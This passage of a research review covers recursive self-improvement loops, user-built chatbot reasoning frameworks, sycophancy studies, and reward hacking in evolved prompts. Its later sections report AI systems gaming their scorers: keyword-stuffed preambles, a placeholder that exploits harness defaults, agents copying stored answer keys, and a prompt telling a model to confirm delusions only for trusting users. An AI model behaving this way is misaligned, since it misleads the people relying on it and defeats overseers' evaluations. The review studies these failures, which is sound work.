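Chen and colleagues searched for papers up to October 2026 that used "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. They found 114 that ran an improvement loop and evaluated the result, 90 of which described their own system as recursive self-improvement. Of these 90, 60% tested the final system on tasks not used for selection, but only 22% ran the whole loop at least twice and tested each outcome. Forty-five claimed that gains accumulated over rounds, and 27 of those tested intermediate versions as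 well as the final one.

Twenty-six of the 90 claimed a better improver. The table shows how they tested this claim.

| Comparison | Studies |
|---|---|
| Earlier and later improvers on the same starting system, equal budgets | 4 |
| The same, but without clearly equal budgets | 3 |
| A run with a changing improver against a run with a frozen one | 7 |
| Some other comparison | 9 |
| None | 3 |

The proposed method did better in 22 of the 23 comparisons. But a comparison with a frozen improver, like the one in MetaSkill-Evolve, only shows whether letting the improver change helps over a whole run. It does not isolate the improver's effect, because the two runs soon reach different systems. Of the four studies that used the strict test, three found the later improver better, and the fourth, on a code-rewriting system called STOP, had mixed results.

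The broader percentages are less certain than the count of four. A language model helped assign the first set of codes, and in a random sample, a third reader agreed with the human coder in 174 of 177 disagreements. For the improver comparisons, an independent coder checked every study that claimed a better improver. The search also leaves out work on prompt optimization that doesn't use the label.

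### When each gain is a fixed fraction of the last

A simple model helps in reading the measured curves. Suppose the first round gains $g_1$ points and every later round gains $r$ times as much as the one before:

$$g_k = g_1\, r^{\,k-1}.$$

If $r$ is below 1, the gains shrink and their total cannot exceed $g_1/(1-r)$. If $r$ is above 1, the gains grow. The table starts from a first gain of eight points.

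| $r$ | Gains in rounds 1 to 5 | Total after five | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 | 15.5 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 8, 7.2, 6.5, 5.8, 5.2 | 32.8 | 80 |
| 1.2 | 8, 9.6, 11.5, 13.8, 16.6 | 59.5 | None |

All three systems kept improving for five rounds, but only the last one's gains compounded. Gains in accuracy can't compound for long because accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a fair test needs tasks that leave plenty of room for improvement.

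The ratio combines two effects, which the test with identical starting systems can separate:

$$r = q \cdot h.$$

Here $h$ is the old improver's gain on the new system divided by its gain in the previous round. This ratio is usually below 1 because the easy improvements have already been made. The factor $q$ is the new improver's gain divided by the old improver's gain on the same system. Gains can shrink even when the improver gets better ($q$ above 1). For gains to hold steady, $q$ must equal $1/h$.

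### MetaRSI's five rounds

In *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured both effects with MetaRSI, which changes much more than prompts. One part writes training data from the model's own attempts. Another edits the harness, meaning the system prompt, memory, tools and skills, and a third trains a small set of added weights. A scheduler decides which part to run next and can rewrite the instructions that the parts follow. After each round, another agent rewrites the scheduler's instructions, a step called the meta-update. That agent never changes, so people still set the top level, as they do with the hyper-mutation prompt in Promptbreeder.

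In the main experiment, the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was used in every role, and only the tests came from outside. Tan and colleagues averaged its scores over command-line tasks, software repair, hard science questions from GPQA and AIME mathematics problems. The first round raised the average from 40.0 to 50.9. They then continued from that system with and without meta-updates. The figures for rounds 3 and 4 are derived from the reported totals.

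| Gain in points | Without meta-updates | With meta-updates |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 (shared) | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| Round 2 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Rounds 3 and 4 together | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Round 5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Total | 20.7 | 26.2 |

Round 2 is one of the audit's four strict tests because both improvers started from the same system. The updated improver gained 7.2 points and the original gained 4.9, so $q$, the ratio of these gains, was about 1.5. The original had gained 10.9 points in round 1, so $h$, the ratio of its second gain to its first, was about 0.45. The product of $q$ and $h$ is 0.66, so the updated improver's gain was about two thirds of the round 1 gain. To match round 1, it would have needed to gain 2.2 times as many points as the original did in round 2.

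From round 2 to round 5, each round's gain was on average 0.52 times the previous one without meta-updates and 0.58 times with them. If those ratios continued, the total gains would level off at about 21.5 and 28 points. The meta-updates therefore made the system better at improving and raised its projected final level, but did not make the gains compound. The extra gain per round from meta-updates also fell, from 2.3 points in round 2 to 0.7 in round 5, although by then the two systems being improved were different.

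Each round had the same budget, so a point of improvement took seven times as much of it in round 5 as in round 2 without meta-updates, and about five times as much with them. Tan and colleagues budget for the meta-updates separately, so the two paths may have used different totals even with equal improvement budgets.

A second experiment is closer to prompt evolution because it kept the weights frozen. Six models from several companies each improved their own harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The average score rose from 80.0% to 91.3% over three rounds, with gains of 7.3, 2.8 and 1.2 points. The second gain was about 0.38 times the first, and the third was about 0.43 times the second. The models had fewer failures left to fix each time, but that explains only part of the decline. The first round removed 36.5% of the failures. If each later round had removed the same share of the remaining failures,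 the gains would have been 4.6 and 2.9 points.

Even this experiment allowed changes to tools as well as text. On the GPQA and AIME questions, harness edits could change only the system prompt. Qwen gained 7.6 and 8.3 points from one round of these edits alone, but Tan and colleagues did not run the prompt-only version for several rounds. SePO's ablation comes closer to testing the effect of a better improver made only of text. Self-editing added 1.44 points, but this test also stopped after one stage.

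### A large first step in CoEvoBench

*CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can develop an agent over many rounds. A researcher model had 24 hours and four GPUs to improve a small target model and its harness. It could inspect failures on one set of tasks but saw only scores on a second, and the final test used a third. Each of five researcher models had three runs on each of five benchmarks. In 73 of the 75 runs on the main target model, the researcher both revised the harness and trained the weights, so this is not a study of prompts alone either.

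In runs that improved, the first candidate usually accounted for about three quarters of the total gain. It was the largest step in 25 of the 28 improving runs that Xiao and colleagues reviewed and found free of cheating. In runs with at least five candidates, the share of candidates after the first that set a new best fell by more than half between the first and second halves of the search. Some decline would occur by chance because a higher record is harder to beat, so Xiao and colleagues shuffled the order of the candidates for comparison. Only the earlier candidates set new bests more often than chance would predict.

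The longest run had 16 candidates. Scores rose quickly at first, but then only two candidates in a long stretch beat the previous best. Both came from revising the harness and then retraining the model to work with it, so further progress required coordinated changes to both.

Two features of the setup make the first step look especially large. First, the target systems started with scores between 0% and 2.5%. On software repair, for instance, the base model could not follow the required action format, and fixing that problem can raise the score only once. Second, the researcher could make many changes before submitting its first candidate for scoring, so the first step may include more work than a later one.

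CoEvoBench measures whether gains accumulate in a target agent, not whether the researcher model improving it gets better. The researcher is a separate model whose weights stay fixed throughout. Its notes and earlier results may help it choose the next step, but the target agent's gains do not make the researcher more capable.

### Why the gains shrink

Curves like these could mean that a frozen model has reached the limit of what text can draw out of it. Tan and colleagues argue that a closed loop can only amplify abilities the system already has, because a model cannot write a correct lesson about something it doesn't know. New knowledge has to come from outside, such as from a document, an expert or a test result. CoEvoBench provides some evidence that the model's weights impose a limit. When Xiao and colleagues kept the evolved harnesses but replaced the base model with its instruction-tuned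 version, the average score rose from 16.9% to 33.9%.

But frozen weights can't be the whole explanation, because MetaRSI's gains also faded when it trained the weights. This is consistent with Tan and colleagues' argument, since the model wrote its own training data. Their experiment doesn't test the argument directly. A direct test would compare two loops that have stopped improving, with only one receiving new outside information.

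Gains may also shrink because the critic is no more reliable than the author, as when a model criticizes its own work without outside feedback. In a self-play study by Chen and colleagues, a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while their hidden accuracy stayed the same. An unreliable critic can't fully explain the curves in MetaRSI and CoEvoBench, where gains shrank even though automatic tests scored the candidates.

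Even with sound tests, a model can waste rounds by misdiagnosing what went wrong. On one set of command-line tasks in CoEvoBench, Qwen3.8-max trained the target model without any gain, concluded that it needed more data, and trained it again. GPT-6 Astra abandoned training after a single comparison showed that training lowered the score. The two runs finished with nearly the same test score, so Astra's better judgment saved effort but did not overcome the plateau.

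The scoring set can also stop providing useful information. A system that solves 94% of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks fails only about five, which gives an optimizer little to learn from. Small gains are also hard to detect, because a gain half as large takes about four times as many questions to detect. In CoEvoBench, the set used to select agents for AppWorld had 51 tasks, so each task changed the score by about two percentage points, and noise would usually hide an improvement of half a point.

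If this were the main cause, adding new and harder tasks should make the gains resume. Neither MetaRSI nor CoEvoBench tried this, so the evidence does not show how much of the plateau comes from the scoring set. The method of proposing edits matters too. APE, whose later rounds asked only for prompts with similar meanings, plateaued early.

### The introspection threshold

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues draw a more general explanation from the theory of computation. They start with a problem the mathematician John von Neumann studied in the 1940s, which was how a machine can build another machine at least as complex as itself. He concluded that machines below some minimum complexity can only build machines simpler than themselves. His self-reproducing machine contains a description of itself, which it follows to build a new machine and then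 copies into that machine.

Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem supplies the equivalent for computer programs. Let $f$ be a procedure that takes any program and always returns a program. Then some program $e$ behaves exactly like $f(e)$:

$$\varphi_e \simeq \varphi_{f(e)},$$

where $\varphi_e$ is what program $e$ computes. Now let $f(x)$ be a program that simulates $x$ for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and prints a revised version of $x$. By the theorem, there is a program that does all this to its own code. The revised program can then revise itself in turn, provided the revision has not destroyed that ability.

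Zhang and colleagues write this procedure as $M \circ V \circ f_T$, which simulates a program for $T$ steps, evaluates it, and modifies it. They describe the output as the revised program itself. Taken literally, the theorem would give a program that behaves the same as its own revision, so the revision would not improve it. The construction works if $f$ returns the program that does the revising, as above.

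The argument requires that evaluation and modification always finish within a limited time, and that the program has an adequate description of itself and can change every relevant part. It does not require the changes to be improvements. Zhang and colleagues also prove that improvement is undecidable in general, meaning that no single procedure can correctly determine whether each possible change is an improvement.

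Their central conjecture is that, in their formal model, a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with this ability to simulate, evaluate and revise itself, which they call introspection. They do not claim that introspection guarantees better performance. For a language model on its own, the self-description would have to cover the weights as well as the prompt. A frozen model can read its full prompt but cannot inspect or change its weights, so prompt evolution does not meet the conjectured requirement.

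This conjecture fits the observed plateaus, but gains could also level off because the easy fixes have run out or the scoring sets are small. Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that any current model has crossed the threshold, so the plateaus can't be compared with results from a model known to be above it. The conjecture also doesn't predict the value of $r$ or the round in which gains should stop. The measured curves are therefore weak evidence for it.

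### Whether stronger models could sustain the loop

A stronger model might diagnose failures more accurately and propose changes that a weaker one would miss. In CoEvoBench, the total gain depended heavily on the researcher model. GPT-6 Astra raised the weighted average score by 30.1 points and Claude Opus 5 by 23.1, while the other three researcher models raised it by 6.8 to 11.2. But Astra made most of its progress early, and further gains became increasingly hard. This suggests that a stronger model increases the first gain, but leaves open whether it also raises the ratio of each later gain to the one before.

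In MetaRSI's experiment with frozen weights, the four models with the highest starting scores gained 26% to 39% as much in the second round as in the first, while the two with the lowest gained 43% and 63% as much. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the higher-scoring models having less room to improve. Because of that difference in room, the comparison can't rule out that model strength helps sustain gains. A better test would use tasks on which every model starts with a low score.

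A loop sustains itself only if its improvements make the next round more productive faster than the remaining problems get harder. MetaRSI's second round fell short because its improver was 1.5 times as productive and needed to be 2.2 times. This result comes from a single comparison on one model, in a loop that also trained weights. A stronger model could close the gap by raising $q$, but it could also use up the easy improvements sooner and lower $h$.

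Falling costs could help too. If each round adds half as much as the last at half the cost, the cost per point stays the same. The total gain still has a limit, but approaching it costs less than if every round cost the same. Even if costs don't fall, several rounds of shrinking gains can be worth the expense for a prompt that is used often enough.

Replacing the frozen model can start a new series of gains, because the new model will fail in different ways. Those gains count as compounding only if the earlier rounds helped build the new model or made its prompts easier to improve. Researchers using a prompt loop with one frozen model can test the second possibility by reusing the evolved optimizer on the new model, but they cannot test the first with such a loop.

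## Reasoning frameworks that users build inside a chat window

Since 2025, many people have reported building reasoning systems that improve themselves, or produce other such systems, just by talking to a chatbot. These systems use no code at all, so no program tests a new version against an old one. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, describes how users and chatbots commonly arrive at a new framework for AI, often one that involves evolution or recursion. Some of these frameworks are public, so readers can compare their makers' claims with what text pasted into a chatbot can do.

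### Three published frameworks

WFGY Core 2.0 is a text that users paste or upload at the start of a chat. Its maker, who writes as PSBigBig, offers a version of about 30 lines and another of a single line with 1,550 characters. According to *WFGY Core 2.0 as a Text-Only Reasoning Layer*, the text tells the model to keep track of the gap between the input, $I$, and the goal, $G$:

$$\delta_s = 1 - \cos(I, G).$$

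The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so a small gap means that the reasoning is close to the goal. The model may connect one line of reasoning to another only if the gap has shrunk and a second quantity is below 0.375. With the default settings, that quantity is

$$W_c = \delta_s P \pm 0.15,$$

where $P$ is the amount by which the gap shrank, or 0.10 if it shrank by less. If the gap falls from 0.6 to 0.5, $W_c$ is at most 0.20 and the model may go on. For gaps between 0 and 1, $W_c$ can reach the limit only if the previous gap was about 0.95 or more. In practice, then, the rule nearly always tells the model to go on if it is getting closer to the goal.

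In *WFGY 2.0*, PSBigBig claimed gains of about 40% in accuracy and 52% in successful reasoning. The launch post, *WFGY Core 2.0*, gave estimates of 25–35% for accuracy and 45–65% for successful reasoning.

*Recursive Cognitive Refinement (RCR)* (Theodore, 2025) is more cautious. Theodore proposed that a model should keep checking its earlier statements until it has resolved the contradictions or run out of time. He hoped this would reduce false statements, but reported no results and asked for help with a pilot test. He kept some details unpublished, partly to protect his intellectual property, so the post doesn't contain a prompt that others could test. The idea resembles Self-Refine, and Theodore recognized one of the same risks, that repeated refinement might never fix a factual error.

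SYLON5.2 divides an answer into logical, emotional and output stages. In *SYLON5.2 Flowchart Revealed*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, Keita wrote that the stages have 64, 4 and 4 turns, each with four phases, which makes 288 calls to the model for every question. Keita estimated that the result was equivalent to an IQ of 230. When another member asked about the calls, Keita said that no outside program makes them and that ChatGPT generates the 288 prompts internally. Keita posted a sample question and excerpts from SYLON's answer, but not the prompts SYLON is said to generate, which the member had also asked to see.

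### What a conversation can and cannot change

These frameworks can change a model's answers for the same reason that "Let's think step by step" once did. A framework that asks for a list of the question's conditions may help the model notice one it would have missed. The model will also adopt the framework's headings, tone and order of steps. Even without a framework, a long conversation may well improve later answers on the same topic, because the user's corrections and facts about the task stay in the context.

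Building a framework in a chat does not change the model's weights, so a new chat starts without it unless the user pastes it in again or the app's memory feature has saved part of it.

A model also can't carry out every procedure in a text. WFGY's text asks for the cosine between two vectors, but a chatbot can't read its own internal vectors, so any value it writes is a guess. The text also gives a formula for rebalancing attention, but the network computes attention from its weights and the tokens in the context. Every sentence in the context influences the result, but none can set it to a chosen value. The model can follow other instructions in the text, such as comparing the entities and constraints in its answer with those in the question.

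SYLON's response time suggests that it does not make 288 separate calls. A forum member called lucid.dev estimated that this many calls would take between 4 and 20 minutes. According to Keita, the reply began after about a second and then appeared at roughly reading speed. The model can write the heading "Turn 64" without going through 63 earlier turns. Keita agreed that the internal prompts were speculative but said the framework still gave useful results. That may be true, and testing the answers could show it whether or not the 288 calls exist.

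Nor can an instruction remove text that is already in the context. Cheng and Song (2026), in *When the Loop Closes*, derive this from the formula for attention. Each earlier token $j$ gets a relevance score $s_j$, which the network turns into a weight:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

An exponential is never zero, so a token that the model has been told to ignore keeps some weight. That weight can be tiny, since a token that scores 10 lower than another gets about 1/22,000 of the other token's weight. An instruction therefore cannot guarantee isolation, but this does not mean that the ignored text will noticeably affect the answer. Cheng and Song accept that such instructions often work.

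### Comparisons that the model only simulates

This limit matters for the test that PSBigBig published with WFGY. A single prompt asks the model to compare three modes: a baseline without the file, the file working in the background, and the file followed step by step. The model has to choose short tasks in five areas, run them in all three modes, fill in a table, and then give an "uplift score" from 0 to 100.

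The model writes one continuous response without opening three sessions, and it has no answer key. If the file is in the context, the model can't produce a baseline without it. It may work through a few tasks, but it can also write 0.70 for the baseline and 0.95 for the full method without solving anything. A prompt that calls the file a reasoning engine and asks how much it helps makes numbers like these likely. The table could show that the file made the answers worse, but the uplift score can't, because its lowest value is zero.

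PSBigBig acknowledges much of this. *WFGY Core 2.0 as a Text-Only Reasoning Layer* describes the comparison as simulated, warns against treating the score as scientific proof, and recommends running three separate sessions with identical tasks. But the launch post offered a similar prompt as its protocol and described its gains as estimates from such runs, so the published gains are probably models' guesses about their own performance. Later documentation from the WFGY project claims no specific gains and recommends scoring saved transcripts against known facts. This method is much better, but the suggested instructions tell the scorer which transcripts used WFGY.

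The first version of WFGY came with stronger claims. In *WFGY 3.0 "Singularity Demo"*, PSBigBig recalls "very rough" gains from 45.3% to 84.0% on GSM8K and from 68.2% to 91.4% on MMLU, and mentions accompanying logs. A prompt can raise a GSM8K score by that much if the model was giving its answers in the wrong format, as ESPO's results showed. The MMLU gain is harder to explain because that test depends heavily on factual knowledge, which a general reasoning text does not supply.

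Some chat apps can run programs. If such a program calls a model in fresh contexts and checks the responses against an answer key, the comparison is real, and the separate calls will appear in the program's log.

### Why a framework can seem to grow

A chatbot that tends to agree with its user gives poor feedback on the user's framework. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* traces this tendency to training on human ratings, which rewards models for guessing what each user wants to read. If a user seems to want a research partner on the verge of a discovery, the model is likely to respond as one. The essay adds that asking the model to be "brutally honest" doesn't help, because a critic that attacks every idea is no better at telling good ideas from bad ones. The essay goes too far in treating nearly all of a model's judgments as worthless, since models can often check answers to logic problems.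 It is much harder to tell from reading a new framework whether it improves reasoning.

Chatbots also become more likely to agree with a user as a conversation gets longer. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), one model played a user who firmly believes something false and defends it for up to 25 turns. Another model judged when the chatbot gave in and stated the false claim as fact. The table shows how often this happened on 100 questions with a false assumption. These figures include the 2% to 8% of cases in which the chatbot did not state the correct position even in its first reply.

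| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

Tang and colleagues analyzed turns in which the model gave in and its reasoning could be read. In 50% to 89% of these turns, the reasoning still contained the correct position. The model had often not been persuaded, so its agreement is weak evidence that the argument was strong. *FIGS* (2026) objects that these conversations are close to continuous cross-examination, unlike ordinary chats. The percentages therefore don't apply directly to people who build frameworks, who usually encourage the model instead of arguing with it.

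Evidence from real use supports this. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025) tested models with two weeks of context from 38 users. Models tended to agree more when they had this context, and stored memory profiles had the largest effect, increasing agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained signs of sycophancy, such as excessive praise or agreement. The study selected these people because of the harm, so the figure does not show how common such conversations are, and it is no reason to assume that someone who builds a framework is unwell.

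The vocabulary of a framework can also give an impression of progress. Once a conversation contains names for modules, stages and versions, the model is likely to reuse them and add others that fit. Each version then looks more detailed and consistent than the last, even if its answers are no more accurate. Prompt optimizers also accumulate unnecessary rules, but they reject new prompts that score badly. In a chat, the user and the model decide what to keep, usually without an independent score.

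Cheng and Song describe an extreme example, a single case that the first author reports from personal experience. The first author built a 23-kilobyte set of prompts with analytical, emotional and self-analyzing modes, and within 48 hours was handing decisions to the model. After asking an acquaintance for criticism that didn't come from an AI, the first author used the system to write the reply. Two acquaintances noticed a change, and one of them later became the co-author. A second design, which required a new conversation for each mode, caused no similar trouble. Cheng and Song say that an existing medical condition could explain some or all of the behavior, and they don't claim that other users would react the same way.

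### A test that a reader can run

A framework's effect on accuracy is fairly easy to measure, because the framework is a text that anyone can save and paste.

1. Save the framework and stop editing it. Write a control prompt of the same length that gives ordinary advice, such as to read the question carefully and check the result.
2. Choose questions with short, known answers that played no part in building the framework. They should be hard enough that the model gets some of them wrong.
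3. Turn off the app's memory and any custom instructions. For each question, open a new chat and paste in one of the two prompts, followed by the question. Use the same model and settings throughout, and alternate between the prompts in case the provider changes something during the test.
4. Ask each question several times with each prompt.
5. Copy out only the final answers, shuffle them, and have someone who doesn't know which prompt produced them mark them against the key. The full replies would give the framework away by its vocabulary.

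The control prompt matters because adding almost any text can change a score, as a note with no advice seemed to do in Mitra and Saluja's experiment. Asking 100 questions three times with each of the two prompts takes 600 chats. A short script can run them, though the framework is still only text.

In this made-up result, the model is correct on 204 of 300 attempts (68%) with the control prompt and 219 (73%) with the framework. The next step is to compare the two prompts question by question.

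| Extra correct answers with the framework, out of three | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| +3 | 2 |
| +2 | 6 |
| +1 | 20 |
| 0 | 54 |
| −1 | 14 |
| −2 | 3 |
| −3 | 1 |

The framework's average advantage is $\bar d = 0.05$, or five percentage points. The differences between questions have a standard deviation of $s_d = 0.326$, so the 95% confidence interval is

$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.05 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{0.326}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.05 \pm 0.064.$$

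Here $n$ is 100, the number of questions, not 300, because repeating a question does not add a new one. The interval runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 11.4, so the framework may help, but the test has not shown it. With 400 questions and the same average and spread, the interval would run from 1.8 to 8.2 points, which would be good evidence that the framework beats ordinary advice for this model and this type of question. An interval from −1 to +1 would show that any effect is too small to matter for most purposes.

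If the whole interval for the accuracy gain is above zero, and someone else gets a similar result with new questions, the claim that the framework improves accuracy is well supported. If the framework makes the model write much longer answers, the tester should ask for answers of similar length in the control prompt, because writing out more steps may improve accuracy on its own.

To support a claim that the framework improves itself, the user also needs to save an early version and a late one, then repeat the test with the early version in place of the control prompt. If the late version performs better, the revisions improved the framework. To test separately whether the framework has also become better at making improvements, the user can have both versions revise the same weak prompt.

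## Reward hacking and the readability of evolved prompts

Many tasks, such as writing essays and reviewing contracts, have no answer key for checking whether a prompt improves accuracy. A loop that evolves prompts for these tasks gets its scores from a model acting as judge or from a program that checks a few measurable features. These scorers make mistakes, and a loop that keeps the highest-scoring prompts will tend toward reward hacking, which means keeping text that exploits the mistakes instead of text that improves the work.

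### Why selection favors flaws in the score

Let $J(p)$ be how well the model really does the task under prompt $p$, and $\hat J(p)$ the score that the harness sees. They differ by an error:

$$\hat J(p) = J(p) + e(p).$$

An error that is the same for every prompt does no harm, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. A judge that gives every answer one point too many still ranks the prompts correctly. The trouble comes from errors that differ between prompts, because the harness picks the highest sum and a large error helps a prompt as much as real quality does. If quality and error vary independently among the candidates, with normal distributions and variances $\sigma_J^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, then error accounts for an average share of

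$$\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_J^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

of the winner's lead over the average candidate. With equal variances, half the lead is error. If the surviving prompts become more alike in quality as the search goes on, the share grows.

Luck on a small set of questions is also an error of this type, but testing the winning prompt on new questions removes it. A flaw in the judge remains, because the judge makes the same mistake on the new questions. A held-out set therefore protects against reward hacking only if a different and better scorer marks it.

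### The essay experiment of 2024

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can happen while the weights stay fixed. One model acted as both author and judge, starting from 23 human-written college application essays. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, the author rewrote it, and the cycle was repeated five times. Both roles used a rubric covering grammar, depth, detail and style. Paid annotators with humanities backgrounds scored every version by the same rubric, three to each essay, and no annotator saw two versions from the same series.

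With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose far above the annotators' and stayed high, while the annotators rated the last versions lower than the ones before. Both sets of scores kept rising only on grammar and punctuation. On the other criteria, the annotators saw no improvement after the first rewrite, or saw the essays get worse.

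One published transcript includes an essay about a student who led a choral speaking team. The judge first gave it 5 out of 10 for details. The author then described the same events in slightly different words, and the score rose to 8. After the author changed a few more words and added two general sentences about leadership, it rose to 9. When the author returned the text unchanged, the judge gave it 7. Some of the scoring was evidently noise, but the judge also raised the score from 5 to 9 for edits that added almost no details.

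Pan and colleagues also gave each essay to a copy of the judge that had not taken part in the conversation. Its scores stayed close to the annotators', so using a model as judge was not enough to cause the inflation. The inflation depended on what the author and the judge had seen. When both could see one earlier round, the judge's scores diverged from the annotators', and they diverged more when both could see three. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a model with the same context in both roles misreads the rubric the same way in each, so the judge misses the author's mistakes.

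GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and the annotators' ratings of its essays were still rising in the later rounds. The experiment is small and covers only two models, both long out of date, but it supports the easy precaution of having the final text scored by a judge with no access to the conversation history.

A loop can also take its feedback from the world. In a concurrent study that Jane Pan and colleagues describe, Alexander Pan and others had a model revise tweets to gain more engagement from simulated readers, and the tweets also became more toxic. Jane Pan's group distinguishes this side effect from the usual kind of reward hacking because avoiding toxicity was a separate goal that the score did not include. The distinction matters little to someone who deploys such a loop, because if clicks or ratings decide which text is kept, anything they don't measure can get worse without affecting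 the selection.

### Cases from 2026

The problem persists in newer models. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of evolving prompts for contract analysis, compliance review and code assessment with models released in 2026. In one run, a judge compared an agent's explanation of a faulty contract clause with a human reviewer's. The judge gave too much weight to certain keywords, and the optimizer added an instruction to open every explanation with a fixed preamble full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent identified defects no more precisely than before. The size of the increase is uncertain because each suite that scored explanations had at most 19 cases.

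The flaw can lie in the harness instead of the judge. Another loop evolved the instructions for a judge that rated software from 1 to 5, and scored each version by how close the judge's ratings came to human ones. One candidate replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without ratings, and the harness filled in a 3 for each missing rating. Human ratings were closer to 3 than to the 4s and 5s the judge had been giving, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the harness promoted the placeholder.

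Agents with access to files opened stored results from earlier evaluations and copied the expected answers, which gave them a perfect score on 47 contract cases. In a sealed environment, the same skill passed 68.1% of the cases. One faulty reference answer exposed the copying because it called an ordinary period a fatal violation. No honest analysis would produce that answer, so a perfect score meant that the agent had seen the key. Wahi now plants such cases to detect copying.

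Rewriting the guide did little to repair the judge. Four rounds of stricter definitions and extra checks left its exact agreement with the reference ratings between 42.6% and 46.3%. Making the judge write its reasons before the score, with the guide unchanged, raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. The gain was five of the 54 software directories, and the reference ratings for 39 of the 54 came from a model that Wahi had calibrated against human ratings. The paper is a single engineer's field report, so it documents ways loops fail but gives little evidence of how often they do.

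*PrefPO* (2026) measures how often optimizers game a prompt's conditions in one type of task. It introduces an optimizer that compares the outputs of two prompts and rewrites only the prompt that produced the worse one, and tests it against TextGrad. The test used 148 requests with precise conditions, such as a minimum length, that GPT-4o did not always meet. The optimizers rewrote the requests, and a model judge looked for edits that gamed the conditions. TextGrad, for instance, changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65", and other edits banned words that the request had never mentioned.

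| Version of the request | Passes all 20 attempts | Flagged as gaming the conditions | Length compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 12.8% | 1 |
| TextGrad | 84.5% | 86% | 14.7 times |
| PrefPO | 82.4% | 37% | 4.7 times |
| PrefPO, told to make minimal changes | 75.7% | 31% | 2.2 times |

The first two methods' pass rates are within each other's margin of error, so TextGrad's additional gaming improved its pass rate little, if at all. The judge flagged 12.8% of requests that no optimizer had changed, and no person checked its verdicts, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages. The hacking is also mild. A reply with exactly 65 sentences meets the original condition, but the added limit on length is unrelated to the request and may make the reply worse.

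### The argument for reading the prompt

Anyone who read the new prompt could see the keyword preamble, the placeholder and the 65 sentences. The weights are frozen, so whatever the loop has learned must be in the text, whereas nobody can read what reinforcement learning has changed in a model's weights.

*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) describes a prompt that GEPA evolved on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195. Several of its lessons include the names of benchmark tasks. One gives the folder and the status code that the checking program expects from a web server, and another quotes phrases, such as "SAMPLING FOR MODEL", that the checker looks for in the output of a statistics program. A reader can see from the prompt, though not from its score alone, that parts of it fit the test and will not help much elsewhere, and can delete those parts.

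People can also monitor a model by reading its reasoning on each task, but some models give no written reasoning. Those that do can leave out decisions simple enough to make without writing them down. The reasoning also covers only one task at a time, so it doesn't show what the model will do on a rare input. A prompt, by contrast, applies to every task, and a person can read it before anyone uses it.

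### Three environments with planted flaws

Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tested this argument in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*. They built three environments with deliberately flawed rewards. In each one, they used GEPA to evolve a system prompt and, for comparison, trained models' weights on the same rewards with reinforcement learning.

In hinted MMLU, half of the exam questions include a hint that points to a wrong answer. The reward goes to the hinted answer where there is a hint and to the correct answer otherwise.

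In targeted sycophancy, simulated users ask about mistaken or speculative ideas, such as a suspicion that the tiles at home are tracking people. The model sees notes from earlier conversations that show whether the user follows AI advice uncritically or checks it with others. It earns reward for agreeing with the false beliefs of trusting users, but not those of skeptical users.

In the word chain task, the model links words so that neighbors form a familiar phrase, as in ROCK, ROLL, DICE, from "rock and roll" and "roll the dice". It then has to criticize its own chain. The grading model also reads this criticism and may deny credit for a link that the first model admits is weak, so the first model does better by insisting that every link is strong.

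Biddulph and Carroll then compared evolved prompts with trained models that hacked about equally often. They checked whether the prompt described the hack and whether the trained model's visible reasoning mentioned it. A significant majority of the prompts that led to frequent hacking described the hack. The trained models mentioned it less consistently in all three environments.

The difference was clear in targeted sycophancy. One evolved prompt told the model to look through the notes and sort users into skeptics, who consult doctors or lawyers or check facts, and believers, who act on advice "without review". It told the model to debunk a skeptic's suspicion as a delusion, but to tell a believer that the same suspicion was objectively true. The trained models only sometimes acknowledged in their reasoning that they did not believe what they were telling the user, and very rarely mentioned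 that they treated trusting users differently.

Biddulph and Carroll chose environments in which a model can hack without reasoning about it, which favors the prompts. Cheating on programming tasks usually takes some planning, and visible reasoning tends to reveal the cheating, so prompts may have a smaller advantage there. The researchers also knew which hack to look for, whereas an auditor of a real system has to recognize a hack that nobody planted, among instructions that may run to hundreds of lines. The sycophancy prompt also contained many rules about bold type and tone. To make such prompts easier to read, Biddulph and Carroll developed a method that removes the parts that do not contribute to the reward.

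### Deleting the hack

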